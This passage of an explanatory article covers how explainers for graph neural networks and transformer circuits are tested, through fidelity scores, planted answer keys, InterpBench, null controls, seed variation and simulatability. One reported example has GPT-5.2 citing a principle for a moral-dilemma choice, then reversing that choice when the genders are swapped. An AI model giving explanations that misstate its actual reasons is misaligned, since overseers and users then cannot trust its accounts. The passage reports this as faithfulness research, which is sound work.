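Deciding how to treat interactions is harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting problem 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting problem would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either one in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

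Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Anyone using the bank's method would have to argue that dividing the score fairly matters more here than showing applicants which corrections would help.

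By the same reasoning, the test for a trained explainer should depend on how its explanations will be used. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs parts whose removal stops it. Someone who wants a small working model of the behaviour needs parts that reproduce it when everything else is patched. Neither would be able to tell from an average of the two scores whether the explainer had found the parts they need.

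### What a fidelity score must report

Readers can interpret a fidelity score only if the researchers report what they removed, what they replaced it with, which inputs they used and how they averaged the results.

The results of these tests also depend on what counts as a single part. GNNs usually treat an undirected link as two directed ones, so deleting one direction still lets messages pass in the other. When Di Mauro and colleagues grouped the two directions, each ranking did best on its own test in all 11 combinations, up from nine.

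A node can still affect the network's output after its features are replaced. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* notes that the published fidelity scores for SubgraphX, another explainer, came from tests that set the selected nodes' features to zero. The links stayed, so those nodes could still pass messages between other parts of the graph.

The choice of inputs also matters. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose explanation ignores marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. For circuits, the inputs include both the original and the counterfactual prompts.

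Averaging can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model's preference for the correct answer is 2 on each of two prompts, and a circuit's is 4 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 2, so the ratio of the averages is a perfect 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares the circuit with the model on each example before averaging, which here gives an average error of 2.

Scores can also depend on whether a test averages changes in logits, the raw scores a GNN produces, or in the probabilities calculated from them. With two classes, a fall in the difference between their logits from 6 to 3 lowers the probability by only 0.045, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46. The graphs that most affect the average change in logits can therefore differ from those that most affect the average change in probability. In one of the combinations Di Mauro and colleagues tested,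 a GCN on BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer's rankings scored higher with silencing than with deletion when the test used logits, but lower when it used probabilities.

The removal score of 0.60 from the start of this section would be usable if it came with a description of how it was measured. For example, the researchers might explain that they deleted five of 30 bonds in both directions, let the GNN recalculate its weights, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability over 500 molecules not used in training. They could also report that they got 0.10 when they deleted five random bonds instead.

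## How is an explainer tested where the right answer is known?

If researchers already know the correct explanation, they can count how many of its parts an explainer finds and avoid most of the choices behind a fidelity score. To know the correct explanation in advance, they either plant a pattern in the data or build a network whose computation they chose.

### Planted patterns and Faber's objection

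The house patterns planted in BA-Shapes determine the labels. But an explainer is supposed to describe the target network, which may have learned another way to get the same labels.

Faber and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several ways an answer key can mislead. One involves the bias, the constant that a network adds to its score. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a ring, and a GNN computes 1 − 2r, where r is 1 if it detects a ring and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "house". On a graph with a house, the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant, so deleting the house does not change it. An explainer that reports no important links is right about this GNN, but its explanation fails completely when graded against the answer key.

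A GNN may also need only part of the pattern. A house has six links, but a GNN could recognise it by the three links of its triangular roof if the graph had no other triangles. An explainer that correctly reported the roof would miss half of the answer key. A poorly trained GNN may not have learned the pattern at all. Conversely, a trivial rule, such as choosing the nearest nodes, can score well by finding the pattern without using the GNN.

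Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems. A GNN can hardly solve the infection task without using the links on the path to the nearest infected node. Shin and colleagues also used this task to test attention.

### GraphXAI

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, present GraphXAI, a library of datasets, explainers and measures. It includes ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs with planted explanations of different sizes and kinds. Because some graphs have several valid explanations, GraphXAI compares an explainer's selection $E$ with each valid explanation $R$ and keeps the best match:

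$$\text{accuracy} = \max_R \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E \cup R|}.$$

If an explainer selects five nodes and four of them belong to a valid explanation of five nodes, the two sets share four of the six distinct nodes they contain, so the accuracy is 0.67. Accepting any valid explanation avoids lowering an explainer's score for choosing one over another, but it can't show which one the GNN used. In MUTAG, for example, carbon rings with either NO₂ or NH₂ count as valid. If a molecule has both, an explainer gets a perfect score for highlighting the NH₂ group even if the GNN relies only on NO₂.

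Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers and found none that did well on every measure. On the ShapeGGen datasets, SubgraphX was the most accurate on average. Explanations were much less faithful when the planted pattern was a house than when it was a triangle. For masks over node features, the best explainer scored only 0.001 better on faithfulness than a random mask.

The cut-off may account for some of the low accuracy scores. Every explainer selected the top 25% of the parts, whatever the size of the planted pattern. In a neighbourhood of 40 nodes, that is ten nodes, so even a perfect ranking would score only 0.5 on a five-node house.

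GraphXAI also includes graphs whose labels depend on a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. Flipping that attribute should change the explanation, but most explainers gave similar explanations before and after. On graphs whose labels did not depend on the attribute, most explanations changed after the flip when they should have stayed the same.

Agarwal and colleagues say that ShapeGGen's planted explanations avoid the problems that Faber and colleagues identified. A generator can ensure that only one pattern in the data determines the label, but it can't guarantee that a particular GNN learns that pattern. Researchers therefore still have to alter the pattern in some graphs and check that the GNN's predictions change accordingly.

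### From a RASP program to a trained transformer

It is safer to choose the network's computation directly. The cases that Tan and colleagues used for Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) start as programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations correspond to operations in a transformer. For example, a short program could compute, at each position in a string, what share of the letters so far are "x":

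1. Set `is_x` to 1 wherever the letter is "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average `is_x` over the selected positions.

For the string "xaxb", `is_x` is 1, 0, 1, 0, and the program outputs 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights without training. An MLP block in the first layer reads the letters and writes `is_x` to the residual stream. In the second layer, an attention head's queries and keys compare positions, so at the third letter the head gives a weight of one third to each of the first three positions. Its values copy `is_x`, and the weighted sum is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

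In a transformer with two layers of four heads each, this circuit uses five of the 110 links. Three run from the input, one each to the MLP block, the head's queries and the head's keys. The other two run from the MLP block to the head's values and from the head to the output. The remaining heads and the other MLP block do nothing.

Weights compiled from a program are unlike those of ordinary networks, and an explainer might find the circuit just by looking for nonzero weights. The InterpBench benchmark therefore trains a new transformer for each program, using Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT). SIIT swaps signals between runs during training so that the new transformer keeps the program's circuit.

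Suppose we run the compiled transformer on "xaxb" but replace `is_x` with its value for "aaxb", which is 0, 0, 1, 0. The output becomes 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.25. We make the same swap in the new transformer, in the MLP block assigned to `is_x`, and train it to give the same four numbers. The "strict" part is that the new transformer has to keep its original answer of 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5 when we swap the output of a component outside the circuit. The weights can take any values that meet these conditions, so they end up closer to those of a normally trained network.

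The training often fails. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs from another collection, TracrBench. For 21 of them, the trained transformer didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one more took too long to compile. The eight that remained may be easier than average. The check on new inputs covers only outputs, so anyone relying on it has to assume that training preserved the circuit inside the transformer.

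### What a known circuit can and can't establish

An explainer that recovers all five links in the example has found the route the information takes, provided the training worked. But a correct answer key can disagree with a good patching test. In the example, the head's queries and keys depend only on position. A corrupted prompt of the same length has the same positions, so patching the query and key links changes nothing. A patching-based method would leave these links out, although they belong to the circuit.

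A set of links can preserve the behaviour without containing every known link. In Tan and colleagues' tests, edge-wise Subnetwork Probing, a mask-learning method, ranked the known links about as well as GCL, with an average precision of 0.51 against 0.49. But it preserved the transformers' behaviour much better, with a circuit-model distance (where 0 is best) of 0.05 against 0.18.

An explainer that succeeds on these transformers may not succeed on ordinary ones. SIIT trains every component outside the circuit to have no effect, whereas ordinary language models can have backup components that take over when another fails. Redundancy, one of the hardest problems for explainers, is therefore less common in InterpBench than in practice. Each InterpBench transformer also performs a single task, while a head in a language model may contribute to many. An ordinary network also may not divide its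 work into steps as neatly as a program does.

When the right answer is known, an explainer's failure is easier to interpret than its success. If it can't find a five-link circuit in a transformer built to have one, there is little reason to trust the circuits it reports in a large language model.

### Null controls

A null control removes something an explainer is supposed to need. If the score stays high, the explainer didn't need it.

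In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a control for explanations of image classifiers, which replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones. Some popular explanation methods produced almost the same heat maps as before, so those maps mostly reflected the image. Gem would fail this control by design, because it doesn't use the target network when it explains a new graph.

Passing the control proves less, because GCL takes activations and gradients as input, so its scores would probably change in a randomised transformer whether or not they were faithful to the trained one. It would be more informative to compare how GCL ranks the 110 links in the two transformers. If the order were nearly the same, GCL would be relying on the layout, for instance because circuits in its training cases often include links to the output. Tan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

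Random explanations are another control, but they have to be the same size as the real ones. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) keeps the top 25% of features or links for every method, including the random ones. For the five-link circuit, choosing five of the 110 links at random would find 0.23 correct links on average, so even a weak explainer would beat random choice. A stricter control would choose links by a simple rule, such as how close they are to the output.

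*GInX-Eval* also scores the planted explanation and its inverse, which gives the most weight to links outside the pattern. If the planted explanation doesn't beat its inverse, the test, the target or the answer key is at fault, and the explainers' scores mean little.

If the explainer is a graph network, researchers can also remove the connections along which it passes messages. Tan and colleagues did this, choosing the settings for the reduced version separately to make the comparison fair. On the line graph, the real connections improved the cross-validation score for all four kinds of message passing. On the original component graph, however, the real connections lowered the score of DAGformer, a transformer for directed graphs, from 0.899 to 0.865 with joint training.

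This control tests whether exchanging information helps, but not whether the information has to follow the transformer's actual pathways. Researchers could test that by shuffling the connections while keeping their number the same.

### Repeating the explanation with a new seed

Neural networks and many explainers start training from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different explanation even when the data and settings are the same.

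*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tests GNNExplainer on GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to four layers, trained to distinguish two kinds of 300-node graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs have links between randomly chosen nodes. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, which creates a few large hubs.

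Each node had four features:

- its degree, or number of links
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which measures how often its neighbours link to each other
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group where every node has at least $k$ links within the group

Every target reached 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer then gave each feature an importance score between 0 and 1. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. But the average degree of the neighbours and the core number often scored as high or higher. The scores also changed with the number of layers, the size of the embeddings and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient scored consistently, and its scores were low.

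The disagreement with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it looks, because Faber's objection applies here too. In the Barabási–Albert graphs, each new node is added with three links, so nearly every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, about 19 of the 300 nodes have fewer than three links, so their core numbers are below 3. A GNN could therefore classify the graphs from core number alone, and GNNExplainer could be right to give core number a high importance.

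The variation between seeds is more worrying, but it has two possible causes. Since several features are enough to classify the graphs, GNNs trained with different seeds may rely on different ones. GNNExplainer may also produce different explanations of the same GNN. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge they can't tell which happened. Researchers could find out by running GNNExplainer with several seeds on one trained GNN. Di Mauro and colleagues' repeated runs often ranked the links of the same graph quite differently, which suggests that the explainer causes at least some of the variation.

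A second experiment used randomised versions of four real networks: the Internet, US airports, human protein interactions and a network of trust between people. Each network had three classes of 100 graphs, and each class preserved a different amount of the original structure. The targets were again perfectly accurate, and the importances varied even more with the number of layers. Unexpectedly, their patterns were similar across these very different networks. The importances may therefore partly reflect the GNN's design or GNNExplainer's biases. Testing a randomised target would help to show whether they do.

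GraphXAI measures stability by how much an explanation changes after a tiny change to the graph that leaves the GNN's behaviour almost the same. PGExplainer was the most stable of the eight explainers. Stability is not enough by itself, because a method that always highlighted the same links would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

### Related cases in the training and test sets

A trained explainer can also score well by copying if the test cases resemble those it has already seen. GCL faced this risk because 56 of the 91 usable transformers shared just eight circuits.

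Suppose researchers had chosen 16 of those 91 at random for testing and trained on the rest. About ten of the 16 would have had a circuit that also appeared in the training set. An explainer that had learned nothing about how to find a new circuit could still get an AUROC of 1 on those ten by recognising the matching case and copying its circuit. Even if it guessed on the other six, its median AUROC would be 1 and its mean about 0.81.

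To prevent this, Tan and colleagues put two cases in the same group if they match in at least one of five ways:

- Their programs are identical after standardising names and replacing specific letters and numbers with placeholders.
- Their programs have the same structure of steps and expressions.
- An analysis of the programs certifies that they always behave identically.
- Their circuits are the same in the form that InterpBench uses for scoring.
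- Their circuits have the same shape, with components of the same type in the same places.

By the first rule, a program that computes the share of "x" matches one that computes the share of "a". If A matches B by program and B matches C by circuit, all three go into one group, even if A and C don't match directly. Each group goes entirely into the training set or the test set, and cross-validation folds don't split groups either.

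The paper gives no score for a random split, so we don't know how much GCL would have gained from one. Tan and colleagues also say that the five rules don't cover every way cases could be related.

Because the training set has only seven groups, a good cross-validation score can depend on a few kinds of circuit. One version of DAGformer scored 0.931 in cross-validation, the fourth-highest of the 46 versions, but averaged 0.796 on the test cases.

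### Predicting what the target will do

A good explanation should also help someone predict what the target will do on new inputs. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct explanation in advance, because they can compare the predictions with the target's actual outputs.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to single neurons in a six-layer language model. The explanation is itself a graph, though the method is not a graph neural network. The graph shows which tokens activate a neuron and which tokens must come before them. For example, a path in the graph might mean that a neuron responds to "except" when "everyone" comes before it.

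The method starts from texts that activate the neuron strongly. It cuts each one to the shortest passage that still produces at least half of the original activation, then replaces each token in turn to see how much the activation falls. If replacing "everyone" lowers the activation from 8 to 2, its importance is 0.75. (The formula in the paper swaps the two activations, which would give −3.) DistilBERT, another language model, suggests substitutes for the important tokens, and the method adds those that keep the activation high.

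A neuron's graph predicts its activity on a new text by matching a token in the text to one listed in the graph, then checking the preceding context. Foote and colleagues took the 20 texts that activated each neuron most and used ten to build the graph and ten to test it. They counted the neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. The graphs predicted firing better than two baselines, one of which looked up each token without its context, which suggests that the context in the graphs is useful.

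The test is still fairly easy, because the new texts are also among those that activate the neuron most. In ordinary text, tokens might match the graph without activating the neuron, or the neuron might respond more weakly to something else. Accurate predictions would also not show what the neuron contributes to the model's output.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations that language models give of their own answers. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. In both cases it sees the original question and answer. If $A_1$ is its accuracy with the explanation and $A_0$ its accuracy without it, the normalised simulatability gain is

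$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.3. An explanation that only encodes the original answer has a gain of zero, since the predictor already has that answer.

The new cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

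Mayne and colleagues also ran a null control, replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Across the five model families, the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the original gain. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from reasons that another model could also have given, and only the small remainder is evidence that a model's explanation reflects something specific to that model.

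*Neuron to Graph* makes its predictions with a fixed rule, so its score doesn't depend on a second model's prior knowledge. The score in the test of self-explanations does, but that test compares predictions made with and without the explanation, and its cases include changes to the input. Correct predictions in either test don't identify the mechanism, and neither does a surrogate's agreement with its target.

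### A test sequence for a GAT explainer

Suppose researchers have trained a GAT to find circuits in small transformers and want to test it on the one that computes the share of "x". They could combine these tests as follows:

1. **Check the answer key.** Run the transformer on new strings, and repeat the SIIT swaps with new pairs of strings. If the outputs don't follow the program, the supposed circuit is wrong, and a score against it says nothing about the GAT.
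2. **Remove related cases from the training set.** Apply the five grouping rules and compare the result with a random split. If the score collapses, the GAT was copying circuits.
3. **Score the GAT against simple rules.** Count the correct links among its top five, and do the same for random links, EAP and a rule that ranks each link by how often it appears in the training circuits. If the GAT doesn't beat the last rule, there is no evidence that it analyses the individual transformer.
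4. **Randomise the transformer's weights.** If the GAT still picks the same links with similar scores, it is relying on the layout.
5. **Change the GAT's graph.** Retrain it with no connections, with shuffled connections and with equal attention weights. If it does as well without connections, message passing doesn't help. Equal results with shuffled connections would refute the claim that the real pathways matter, and equal results with equal weights would refute the claim that learned attention does.
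6. **Repeat with new seeds.** Retrain the GAT several times and apply each version to the same transformer. If the circuits differ, a single run isn't reliable. Then retrain the transformer on the same program. SIIT should preserve the circuit, so if the GAT's answer changes, it is responding to details of the weights that don't matter to the computation.
7. **Predict the effects of new interventions.** Use the GAT's circuit to forecast which patches will change the output on new strings, before making them. If the forecasts are no better than those from a shuffled circuit, the GAT's circuit doesn't describe how the transformer works.
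8. **Try an ordinary transformer.** Train one on the same task without SIIT and repeat the tests that don't need an answer key. If the GAT's forecasts now fail, its success depended on the way researchers built the earlier transformers.
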